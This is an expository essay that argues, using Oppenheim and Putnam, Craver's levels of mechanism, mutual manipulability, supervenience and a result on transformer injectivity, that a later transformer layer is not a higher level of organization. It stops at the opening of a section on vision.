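# Transformer Layers and Levels of Organization: Why a Later Layer Is Not a Higher Level

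## Levels of organization and transformer layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which adds something to the result of the layer before. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. A layer's depth is its position in this sequence, counted from the input. The idea of a level of organization is much older and comes from biology and the philosophy of science. Molecules make up cells and cells make up organisms, so cells are at a higher level than molecules, and organisms are at a higher level than cells. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, often say that early layers hold "low-level" content and late layers hold "high-level" content. This makes the network sound like the hierarchies that biologists describe. Whether it is one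 depends on what a level of organization is and what a transformer layer does.

The textbook *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical statement of the idea. It says that in models like BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, "each layer captures a different level of linguistic information". According to the book, early layers capture the identity of tokens (words or pieces of words) and simple syntactic patterns, middle layers capture grammatical structure such as subject-verb agreement, and late layers capture meaning, "often containing the most abstract and context-aware features of the input text".

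Hsieh and colleagues' illustration gives this very little support. They run one sentence, about a cat on a mat, through BERT, average each layer's output into a single number, and plot the thirteen results (one for the initial embedding and one for each of the twelve layers). The curve starts fairly high, drops, stays flat through the middle and rises sharply at the end. They take the flat stretch to be syntax and the rise to be semantics. But an average activation doesn't show what the activations represent, so a network that handled meaning first and grammar last could produce the same curve.

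The idea does not depend on that plot, and it is still current. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), a paper on models that take in images as well as text, describes "a depth-ordered hierarchy of abstraction" as a recurring theme of earlier research. Its examples include BERT, as well as speech models in which the sequence runs from acoustic features to single speech sounds and then to words. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise describes later layers of language models as encoding "increasingly abstract semantic content". Its experiment fits a little awkwardly with a steady rise through the layers, though, because the layer whose internal state best separated good answers from bad ones was only 56 to 70 percent of the way through the five models tested, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

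None of these authors claims that a late layer consists of early layers in the way that an organism consists of cells. They may well be using "level" in a looser sense. But the strict and loose senses both suggest a stack with a bottom and a top, so it is easy to shift from one to the other without noticing.

### Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels

The best-known strict version is in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). The philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam sorted the things that science studies into six levels: elementary particles (level 1), atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups (level 6).

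Oppenheim and Putnam used these levels to ask whether all of science could eventually rest on the laws of a single discipline, in practice physics, and how reduction might get it there. On the definition they adopted, one theory reduces to another if the reduced theory uses terms that the reducing theory lacks, the reducing theory explains every observation that the reduced one explains, and the reducing theory is at least as well systematized, meaning roughly that any extra complexity is offset by extra explanatory power. They called a reduction a micro-reduction when the reducing science deals with the parts of the things that the reduced science deals with. For example, a science of cells would micro-reduce a science of multicellular organisms if it explained everything that the science of organisms explains, because organisms decompose into cells.

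The levels themselves need something weaker. Suppose that nobody has yet derived a single law about organisms from laws about cells. Organisms still decompose into cells, so the science of cells is still what Oppenheim and Putnam call a "potential micro-reducer" of the science of organisms. They chose their levels so that this relation always holds between a level and the one above it, and they set six conditions that any such system has to meet:

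1. There are several levels.
2. The number of levels is finite.
3. There is a unique lowest level.
4. Anything on a level above the lowest decomposes into things that belong to the next lower level.
5. Nothing on any level has a part that belongs to a higher level.
6. The choice of levels is "natural" and defensible by the science of the day, so that each step down is a crucial step in reduction.

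A thing at one level must decompose entirely into parts that belong to the next level down, so membership is nested. A cat decomposes into cells, but also into molecules, atoms and particles, so it belongs to all of those levels too. Because cats belong to these lower levels, a physicist's law about all physical objects covers them, though only as physical objects. Oppenheim and Putnam call the highest level to which a thing belongs its "proper" level, which for the cat is level 5.

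The relation between levels is transitive: if organisms have cells as parts and cells have molecules as parts, then organisms have molecules as parts. It also runs only one way. Inorganic matter has no living parts, so physics could not reduce to psychology, though psychology could perhaps reduce to physics. Transitivity was important to Oppenheim and Putnam's programme because it meant that successive reductions would combine into one. They thought it absurd to expect anyone to explain a regularity in human behaviour directly from subatomic theory, but not absurd that someone might explain behaviour by neurons, neurons by biochemistry and molecules by atomic physics. Physics would then have explained behaviour in principle, even if nobody could ever carry out the calculation for one person.

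In the widest sense that Oppenheim and Putnam consider, a part is anything that lies inside a whole in space or time. They also allow a narrower sense, in which a whole must be a structured organization of its elements, and some things then have no level. In their example of a man in a phone booth, the man belongs to level 5 and the booth to level 3, but the combination belongs to no level. This did not worry them, since a theory that covers the man and a theory that covers the booth together cover both. They also wanted to exclude trivial reductions. For example, one could define "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, and then "explain" the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To prevent this, Oppenheim and Putnam attach to each level a list of the properties that scientists ordinarily use to describe things at that level, and they require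 the explanation to use only properties on the list.

Oppenheim and Putnam point out that, on the scientific picture of their day, atoms existed before molecules, and single cells before animals. They count this in favour of their programme, because if the parts existed first and came together to form the whole, it is natural to expect the parts to explain the whole. Coming earlier is evidence for their programme here, but it does not define a lower level. Their own material includes an example where the two differ. As far as anyone has observed, cells come only from other cells, which are also at level 4, and never assemble out of loose molecules. A cell is still at a higher level than its molecules because it consists of them.

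In their 1958 paper, Oppenheim and Putnam list the "nerve nets" of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts among the hopeful signs that organisms can be explained in terms of their cells. These are idealized networks of on-off neurons that can carry out any definite sequence of logical steps. The McCulloch–Pitts network had about ten thousand elements, compared with an estimated ten billion neurons in the brain. Such networks offered hypothetical explanations of memory and shape recognition. Both explain the nervous system as a whole in terms of the neurons that make it up, regardless of how far a given neuron is from the input.

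Oppenheim and Putnam offered this scheme as a working hypothesis and acknowledged that it idealizes actual science. They called the six disciplines that match the six levels largely fictitious, since no actual science deals strictly with molecules and combinations of molecules. Later philosophers have doubted whether nature has such levels at all. The 1958 definition is still useful because it is explicit enough to test cases against.

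### Other senses of "level"

Thirty years later, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski distinguished three meanings of "level" in brain science in *Perspectives on Cognitive Neuroscience* (1988).

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of *analysis*: what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries out that procedure. These are three kinds of question about the same system, so no part of the brain is at the "computational level" with another part below it.

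Levels of *organization* are ranks of structure, similar to Oppenheim and Putnam's but confined to the nervous system: molecules, synapses, neurons, networks, layers, maps and systems. The word "layers" could mislead readers who come from machine learning. Churchland and Sejnowski use it for the sheets of cells stacked in the cortex. These sheets form a level because they contain neurons and help make up larger structures. They all belong to that same level, whether they lie near the surface of the cortex or deep inside it.

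In levels of *processing*, a cell is higher the more connections separate it from the sense organs. Cells in the primary visual cortex are higher than cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and those are higher than the ganglion cells of the retina that feed them. This order is one of cause and effect, not composition, since the visual cortex does not consist of retinal cells. The order is also somewhat untidy, because many connections in the brain run backwards as well.

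Carl Craver's *Levels* (2015) gives a longer list, which includes levels of abstraction, aggregation, causation, explanation, implementation, realization and size, as well as levels of whole sciences and of theories. The metaphor fits so many cases because it requires only a set of items and some criterion for ranking them. Craver regards many of these uses as legitimate, but he objects to carrying assumptions from one use to another. To guard against this, he proposes three questions about any talk of levels: what kinds of items are ranked, what relation puts two items at different levels, and what puts two items at the same level? The following table shows that the answers differ a good deal even among the cases discussed so far.

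| Use of "level" | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of high school | Students | Being further through the course | Being in the same year |
| Size scales | Physical things | Being larger | Being of roughly equal size |
| Marr's levels of analysis | Questions about one system | Asking what and why before how | Being the same kind of question |
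| Oppenheim and Putnam's levels | Things that science studies | Having things of the lower level as parts | Having the same "proper" level |
| Levels of processing | Cells or areas of the brain | Lying further from the senses | Lying equally far from the senses |

Craver also uses the questions against the 1958 picture, which he likens to the layers of a cake. Oppenheim and Putnam in effect combined three rankings, of things, sciences and theories, that match only loosely. Neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals, so their science has no single level. Several sciences can also share one level. Camillo Golgi stained cells with silver nitrate, and Alan Hodgkin measured electrical currents in the giant axon of the squid. Both studied cells, but they would have given quite different lists of a cell's relevant parts. Ranking sciences by the size of what they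 study doesn't work either, since astrophysicists study far larger things than economists do, and few people would put astrophysics at a higher level than economics. Craver prefers levels of mechanism, which are local and apply only between one mechanism and its working components.

The sentence about BERT from Hsieh and colleagues is ambiguous on Craver's first question. It might rank the layers, or it might rank kinds of linguistic information and report the layer in which each kind appears. The difference matters because the kinds of information could stand in one relation while the layers stand in another. For example, spoken words consist of speech sounds, however the network that recognizes them is arranged.

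### The path of one token through a transformer

Any answer to Craver's questions for a transformer has to start from what there is inside one to rank. The prompt "Rome is in" will serve as an example. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it in their survey, and the expected next word is "Italy". Suppose that each word is one token. The primer deals mainly with decoder-only models, the GPT-like design in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. (BERT is an encoder, in which every position can draw on the whole text. Ferrando and colleagues consider most of their account relevant to encoders as well.)

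The last token, "in", enters the model through the *embedding*, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "in", which is a vector of *d* numbers. The size *d* ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector contains nothing about Rome yet, and it would be the same if the prompt had begun with Paris.

This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, a term that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made standard in interpretability. Each position in the text has its own running vector, and the layers act only by adding to it. In the paper's terms, a component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding another vector of the same length. The old vector bypasses the component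 unchanged, on a path called a skip connection.

One layer consists of two sublayers, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Elhage and colleagues also call each sublayer a layer, as in "attention layer" and "MLP layer", but when people say GPT-3 has 96 layers, they are counting pairs of sublayers. Before each sublayer, modern models normalize the input vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and only rescale. Early transformers normalized after each sublayer instead.

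*Attention* comes first. It is the step that moves information from one position to another, and it has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector *q* from the current position and a key vector *k* from every position it may draw on. The match between them determines how much weight each position gets:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

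Here *i* is the current position, *j* runs over the positions up to and including *i*, $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes a value vector from each of those positions, averages them with these weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The sum of all the heads' outputs is the attention output, which the model adds to the stream. At the token "in", a head that puts most of its weight on the first position can copy information about Rome from there. Separate sets of learned parameters determine which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them.

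The *MLP* then works on each position separately. It multiplies the updated vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to length *d*. The entries in the middle are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The layer ends when the model adds the MLP's output to the stream.

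In symbols, with $x^{(l)}$ for the vector that enters a layer and $x^{(l+1)}$ for the vector that leaves it,

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The vector after the layer is the vector before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. Attention runs before the MLP within the layer, which the sum doesn't show. The MLP's input is $x^{(l)}$ plus the attention output, so if attention has just brought information about Rome to the position of "in", the MLP in the same layer can already use it.

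Each later layer repeats the procedure with its own weights. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts the final vector at the position of "in" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the relevant geography, "Italy" gets a high probability.

### Features, probes and activation patching

Claims about what a layer "holds" or "captures" are claims about *features*, a term that Ferrando and colleagues concede has no agreed definition. It usually means a property of the input that the network represents and a person could understand, such as being a noun or expressing a positive sentiment. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. The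 classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris", as if a single direction represented "capital of".

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a feature from the activations at some layer, then scores on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hsieh and colleagues train a classifier to separate nouns from verbs on BERT's vectors for four words ("cat", "run", "dog" and "jump"), test it on the same four words, and report an accuracy of 100 percent. This is weak evidence about BERT, because with hundreds of dimensions and four points, a classifier could almost certainly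 have matched any labels. Careful researchers therefore compare a probe with a control, such as a second probe trained on randomized labels.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves a component's activation, then runs the model on a different input and replaces that component's activation with the saved one. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the first input is "Paris is in" and the second is "Rome is in". Replacing one MLP's output in the Rome run with its output from the Paris run changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France", which is evidence that this output carries the information that determines the country. The model recomputes everything after the patched component, while everything before it keeps its value from the Rome run.

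## Testing whether a later layer is a higher level

In a language model with 32 layers, layer 20 comes later in the computation than layer 10. To also be at a higher level of organization, it would have to relate to layer 10 roughly as an organism relates to one of its cells. Oppenheim and Putnam's six conditions are a strict test of this, since many biological systems may fail them too. Craver's levels of mechanism are a fairer test, because they only have to hold within a single system.

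### Levels of mechanism

A mechanism, in this sense, is a set of parts that together do something none of them could do alone. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) uses the eye as an example. The eye as a whole converts light into signals in the optic nerve. One level down, the lens focuses the light and the retina turns it into signals. The retina's activity consists of the activity of rods and cones, cells whose electrical state changes with the light they receive. Inside a rod, the pigment rhodopsin absorbs light and starts a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels in the cell's membrane.

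Under Craver's definition, X's activity is at a lower level than S's activity if and only if it is a component in S's activity, meaning that it is part of that activity in space and time and also contributes to it. This excludes parts that are present but don't contribute. In Craver's example, Eric plays for a champion pool team. The muscles that move his cue contribute to the victory, but his hair doesn't, though it is just as much a part of him.

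By this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is at a higher level than the filtering units of the kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. For the same reason, nobody can know in advance how many levels a system has.

The eye also has two parts, the lens and the retina, that are related like two transformer layers. Light passes through the lens before it reaches the retina, so the retina is downstream of the lens. But the lens is not a component of the retina, since both are components of the eye. The following table applies Craver's three questions to layers and to levels of mechanism.

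| Question | Layers, ordered by depth | Levels of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of items does the order rank? | The layers of one network | The activity of a mechanism and the activities of its components |
| What makes one item higher? | Coming later in the computation | Having the other as a working component |
| What puts two items at the same level? | Having the same position in the sequence, as all the attention heads of layer 10 do | Only that both belong to one mechanism and neither is a component of the other |

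The last answer is deliberately weak. By that criterion, layers 10 and 20 are at the same level, since both are components of the network. But layer 10 is also at the same level as a single attention head inside layer 20, even though the head is at a lower level than layer 20. The philosopher Lindley Darden raised the general form of this problem, and Craver accepts the consequence. In his account, only differences of level matter.

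Layers are ordered as levels of processing. Craver distinguishes this kind of level from two others in a footnote: "Levels of realization and organization are not earlier or later than one another." In the brain, backward connections complicate the order of processing. A single pass through a transformer has no such connections, so layers are a clearer case of levels of processing than brain areas are.

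A later layer is further downstream, but it could also be at a higher level of mechanism, since the same items can be ordered in two ways at once. Army ranks, for example, are an order of command and may also be an order of pay. Four tests help determine whether layers have both orders.

### Parthood and time

Layer 10 is part of the network because its weights are among the network's weights and its computation is one stage of the network's computation. It is not part of layer 20, which has its own attention heads and MLP neurons and none of layer 10's. The vector that leaves layer 20 is a sum in which layer 10's output and layer 20's own output are separate terms.

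Size and speed also suggest that a later layer is not a higher level. Craver and Bechtel note that no component can be larger than the mechanism it belongs to, and that the activity of the whole takes longer than the activities of its parts. For example, rhodopsin absorbs light faster than the rod cell's voltage changes in response. In most transformers, all the layers have the same shape, so layer 20 has as many parameters as layer 10 and takes about as long to run. If layer 20 contained layer 10 as a component, it should be larger and slower.

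The time test relies on the difference between constitution and causation. Constitution is the relation between a whole's behaviour and the organized behaviour of its parts at the same time. When a heart beats, its chambers contract in a certain order, and this organized movement is the heartbeat, not an earlier event that causes it.

On timing, constitution requires only that the part's activity fall within the period of the whole's activity, so a part can finish before the whole does. In the conversion of light, for example, rhodopsin changes shape early and the optic nerve fires late. Layer 10 doesn't meet this requirement as a part of layer 20, because layer 20's input depends on layer 10, so for any given token layer 10 has finished before layer 20 begins.

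When a company splits a large model across several chips, layer 10 may be processing one text while layer 20 processes another. These computations happen at the same time but are unrelated, so neither could be part of the other.

### Mutual manipulability

Biologists usually find out whether something is a component by interfering with it. They damage or stimulate a part and observe the whole, or they set the whole to work and observe the part, as when a volunteer does a memory task in a brain scanner. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver turned this practice into a criterion, mutual manipulability. As Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, state it, the activity of X is constitutively relevant to the activity of S if and only if three conditions hold:

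1. X and its activity are parts of S and its activity in space and time.
2. Some possible intervention on X's activity changes S's activity.
3. Some possible intervention on S's activity changes X's activity.

Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, their internal pressure drops, and their tissue collapses. The release of potassium passes the test because interfering with this part, using a chemical that blocks potassium channels, affects the movement, and setting off the movement with a touch affects the potassium in the cells.

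Layer 10 also passes the test for being a component, if the whole is the network completing "Rome is in". Patching layer 10's output can change the model's answer, and changing the prompt to "Paris is in" changes what layer 10 computes. By the same reasoning, layer 20 is a component of the network's behaviour.

But layer 10 fails the test if layer 20 is taken as the whole. Patching layer 10 changes what happens in layer 20, which meets condition 2. Patching layer 20 doesn't change layer 10 in that pass, because layer 10 has already run and nothing feeds back into it. Condition 3 therefore fails, as does condition 1.

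Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that a negative result of this kind is usually hard to establish. One successful experiment in each direction shows that the interventions are possible, but showing that they are impossible requires an argument from many failures or from theory. A brain could always contain an undiscovered connection. A transformer is easier because its equations are known, and they contain no path from layer 20 back to layer 10 within a forward pass.

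If a patch at layer 20 changes the token that the model produces, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, and layer 10 then processes something different. Over a long answer, each layer can therefore affect the other. This loosely satisfies conditions 2 and 3, but condition 1 still fails. Influence in both directions without parthood is just feedback, like the feedback between a thermostat and room temperature.

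The main objection to mutual manipulability concerns what counts as an intervention. Craver relied on the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. The intervention may affect Y only through X. If a drug lowers blood pressure and separately causes headaches, giving people the drug would not show that low blood pressure causes headaches.

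No intervention on a whole can be clean in this sense. The Mimosa's movement consists of changes in its cells, so nobody can change the movement without also changing the cells. Philosophers call an intervention that changes two things at once "fat-handed." According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, Craver's test therefore has an unwelcome result either way. If it requires clean interventions, nothing is ever a component of anything, and if it doesn't, wholes and parts cause each other and constitution becomes a form of causation. The philosopher Beate Krickel sums up the wider complaint as one of inconsistency, because the test uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed to be non-causal.

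Woodward later relaxed his definition to allow for such cases, and Baumgartner and Gebharter refine it further so that the two bad results no longer follow. But they find that mutual manipulability alone then provides no evidence of constitution. They propose treating fat-handedness as additional evidence. If every intervention on the whole also changes its parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of them. Baumgartner and Casini developed a related proposal in 2017, the No De-Coupling account. Şerban and Holm describe it in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* as the view that constitution best explains why nobody can break the coupling between a mechanism and its components.

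Others reject the objection. Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, replies that scientists carry out these experiments all the time, so an argument that they are impossible must be flawed. On his account, an experimenter who acts on the input to a mechanism causes changes in some of its parts, those parts cause changes in others, and all of them together make up the whole. He adds that Craver's book has its own definition of an ideal intervention and that the critics ignore it. Krickel, in the discussion under Piccinini's post, doubted that this definition avoids the problem. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), also defend the account against the charge that it confuses causation with constitution.

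The conclusion about layers 10 and 20 holds whichever side of this dispute is right. The critics object that no experiment can separate a whole from its parts, but researchers routinely separate layers, since a patch at layer 20 changes layer 20 and leaves layer 10 unchanged. The No De-Coupling account therefore gives no reason to suppose that layer 20 consists of layer 10. The conclusion holds even if constitution is a form of causation, a view Baumgartner and Gebharter attribute to Leuridan (2012). He means causation in both directions, and within a forward pass earlier layers influence later ones but not the reverse.

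The dispute matters more for the positive result, that layer 10 is a component of the network's behaviour. Changing the prompt changes layer 10 through an ordinary causal chain that begins at the embedding, so this experiment alone can't show constitution. But we don't need the experiment to establish the result, because we can see from the model's design that layer 10 is one of its working parts.

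### Causation between levels

Craver and Bechtel hold that causes and effects in a mechanism are always at the same level, and that only constitution connects one level with another. They borrow an example from Patricia Churchland, who found an explanation of microwave ovens in a Betty Crocker cookbook. The book correctly says that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, but then adds that the molecules rub together and produce heat by friction. This is a mistake, because the heat of the food *is* the motion of its molecules, not an effect of that motion.

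Many everyday explanations seem to cross levels, and Craver and Bechtel try to show that each combines causation within a level with constitution between levels. Suppose a general dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops and no longer supplies oxygen to her tissues, so they stop working. These are causes and effects among her parts. Her death consists of the failure of all these tissues, so the failure doesn't cause her death.

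Explanations that seem to run downwards can be analyzed in the same way. When Hal starts to play tennis, nerve signals make his muscles contract, the contractions use up the cells' store of energy, and the products of that reaction speed up the breakdown of glucose, so the cells take up more of it. Someone might say that the game caused this change in the cells, but the nerve signals and contractions that caused it are part of playing tennis. Similarly, someone might say that an attention head in layer 10 focused on "Rome" because the model was completing a sentence about geography. In more detail, the tokens of the prompt affected the early layers, which affected the head, and all of this was part of completing the sentence.

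Craver and Bechtel support their view with several common assumptions about causation. Causes and effects are distinct, meaning that neither contains the other. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half. Causes also normally come before their effects, and the dependence usually runs one way. For example, the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but changing the shadow doesn't affect the sun. Wholes and parts, however, overlap and change together.

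Successful patching experiments show that changes in layer 10 cause changes in layer 20. If layers were levels of mechanism, every forward pass would involve causation between levels, which Craver and Bechtel reject. If they are right, layers are not levels of mechanism.

On its own, this test is weaker than the other three because it relies on a disputed thesis. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of their arguments is decisive. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, argues that an important group of relations between levels is causal. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* defends the opposite view and interprets the experiments on wholes and parts as fat-handed interventions. If Harinen is right, layers 10 and 20 could be at different levels even though layer 10 causes changes in layer 20.

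It would not support the idea either. The general could also have died of a virus, which is far smaller than she is and not a component of any of her mechanisms. The virus would harm her through ordinary cause and effect, with no levels of mechanism between them. Layer 10 affects layer 20 in the same ordinary way, since the layers are distinct, layer 10 runs first, and the influence goes in one direction.

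### The first ten layers as a part of the first twenty

The hierarchical reading is more plausible if it ranks larger pieces of the network. The first ten layers are a proper part of the first twenty. Their activity contributes to what the first twenty do and occurs within the time the first twenty take. Changing the first ten layers changes the behaviour of the first twenty, and giving the first twenty a different prompt changes the behaviour of the first ten. By Craver's definition, the activity of the first ten layers is therefore at a lower level of mechanism than that of the first twenty.

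Treating all the layers up to a given point as one mechanism is less arbitrary than it may sound. Craver warns against dividing things without regard to how they work, as if a dog consisted of a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. A boundary between layers is a better place to cut, because each layer does a definite piece of work and the next layer starts from the result. This reading also fits how researchers collect evidence. When they train a probe on the state after layer 20, they examine what the first twenty layers have produced together, so it seems fair to attribute what they find to those layers as a whole.

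But this ranks stretches of the network, not layers. Layer 20 is a component of the first twenty layers, just as layer 10 is. Layers 11 to 20 together are another component, so they too are at a lower level than the first twenty, and nothing puts them above layers 1 to 10. The same reasoning from the other end of the network would reverse the order. Layers 20 to 32 are a proper part of layers 10 to 32, so if each layer took the level of the stretch that starts with it and ends at layer 32, layer 10 would be at a higher level than layer 20.

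Every process that takes time has shorter stretches contained within longer ones. For example, the first half of a sentence is part of the whole sentence, but the second half is not at a higher level than the first.

The state after layer 20 is the product of a larger mechanism than the state after layer 10, but a product is different from the process that leads to it. Craver shows how easy it is to confuse the two with the example of long-term potentiation, in which rapid stimulation strengthens the connection between two neurons. One stage of this process is the opening of certain receptors. The opening is a component of the process, but it is a *cause* of the product, the strengthened connection. An experimenter who opens the receptors directly can strengthen the connection without the earlier stages.

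Activation patching can do the same in a transformer. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "Rome is in" and, after layer 15, replaces the vectors at all positions with those saved from a run on "Paris is in". The state after layer 20 is then the same as in the Paris run, even though the first ten layers processed Rome. Those layers are normally a component of the process that produces the state, but they are not a component of the state itself. Since a probe reads the state, its findings are about something the earlier layers caused.

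### Supervenience

Another argument for treating later layers as higher levels appeals to supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. For example, two pots of soup can't differ in temperature unless their molecules move differently. Baumgartner and Gebharter consider it uncontroversial that the behaviour of a mechanism supervenes on the behaviour of its components. If the state after layer 20 supervenes on the state after layer 10, that seems to suggest that the later state is at a higher level.

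At first sight, it does. Write $H^{(10)}$ for the state after layer 10 at all positions in the text, a matrix with one row per token, and $H^{(20)}$ for the state after layer 20. Layers 11 to 20 then act as a function $F$:

$$H^{(20)} = F\left(H^{(10)}\right)$$

The function is deterministic and has no other input that varies, so if two prompts lead to different states after layer 20, they must already have led to different states after layer 10. The state has to include all positions because the attention heads in layers 11 to 20 move information between them. For example, the vector at "in" after layer 10 does not by itself determine the vector at "in" after layer 20, since a later head may still add information from the position of "Rome".

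However, a later state depends on an earlier one in this way in any deterministic process. The position of a clock's hands at noon fixes their position at one o'clock, as long as nobody touches them in between. Supervenience has no such proviso. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's definition, a change above *necessarily* comes with a change below. The replacement after layer 15 changed the state after layer 20 without changing the state after layer 10. This is impossible with soup because, as Craver observes, nobody can intervene on a property of a whole without changing what the property supervenes on.

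Craver also notes that, on most accounts, when one property realizes another, a single object has both, as the same soup has a temperature and a certain motion of its molecules. But realization relates properties that an object has at the same time. A pond that is liquid in autumn and frozen in winter has two successive states, and neither realizes the other. The same applies to the residual stream, even if a defender of the hierarchy counts it as a single object that is in one state at an earlier layer and another at a later layer.

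### Whether many earlier states lead to one later state

Another reason temperature is a good example of a higher-level property is that a vast number of different molecular motions give the same temperature. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and it is a large part of why a higher-level description can ignore detail. If layer 20 were related to layer 10 in the same way, we would expect many different states after layer 10 to lead to the same state after layer 20.

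The parts of a transformer suggest that this might happen often. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the linear transformations in MLPs, the normalization steps and the attention operations can all give the same output for different inputs. Normalization, for example, divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so a vector and its double give practically the same result.

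But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that these losses almost never result in a loss for the whole model. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum text length and smooth components. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final vector at the last token.

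The proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The two prompts collide when $h(\theta)$ is zero. Every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong kind of smoothness), so $h$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw lands in it with probability zero. A single choice of parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that preserve the embedding of the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore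 avoid collisions with probability one. Training doesn't cause collisions, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set that thin.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six existing language models and found none in billions of comparisons. In models from the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, even the closest pairs of last-token states were much further apart than 10⁻⁶, the distance below which a pair counted as a collision. In the smallest GPT-2 model the distances grew with depth, whereas one would expect them to shrink if later layers merged earlier states.

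Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the result to recover a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. This works because the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

The theorem concerns final states, but Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to the complete state after any layer. If two prompts shared the complete state after layer 20, they would also share everything computed from it, including the final vector, which the theorem rules out. The state after layer 20 therefore identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the state after layer 10. So in ordinary runs, each of the two states determines the other. The state after layer 10 can't differ unless the state after layer 20 also differs, so the argument from supervenience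 would equally support calling layer 10 the higher level. Multiple realization also fails, because each state that a prompt can produce after layer 20 comes from exactly one state after layer 10.

The theorem does not cover models with non-smooth activation functions or quantized models, whose numbers engineers have rounded to save memory, and collisions are certain if two tokens have the same embedding. It also concerns only the states that prompts can produce, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* calls language models invertible only in this restricted sense. A patched state may not correspond to any prompt, and the theorem does not rule out two such states leading to the same result. Two different states can also be so close that the difference has no noticeable effect on the model's answer.

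That last point suggests that the argument from multiple realization works better for features than for complete states. "Rome is in", "Milan is in" and "Venice is in" lead to different states after layer 20, but these states may all contain a feature that favours "Italy" as the next word. In that case, many earlier states lead to one later feature. Researchers who call late layers "high-level" usually have features of this kind in mind.

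The "Italy" feature relates to the complete states after layer 20 that contain it much as a temperature relates to the molecular motions that give rise to it, but this relation holds within layer 20. The states after layer 10 are earlier causes of the feature, and different states can produce it just as a match, a spark or a bolt of lightning can each start a fire. Treating many detailed states as one to simplify a description is a form of coarse-graining, and it is possible at any depth. For example, a researcher can group the states after layer 10 by whether the current token is a noun. This description is more abstract than the complete state but no later in the network.

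## Why depth came to be read as a hierarchy in vision

The habit of treating depth as a hierarchy comes from research on vision, first in animals and later in artificial networks. The idea has more support in vision than in language models, because later stages of a visual system often respond to larger and more complex things than earlier stages do.

### The order of areas in the visual cortex

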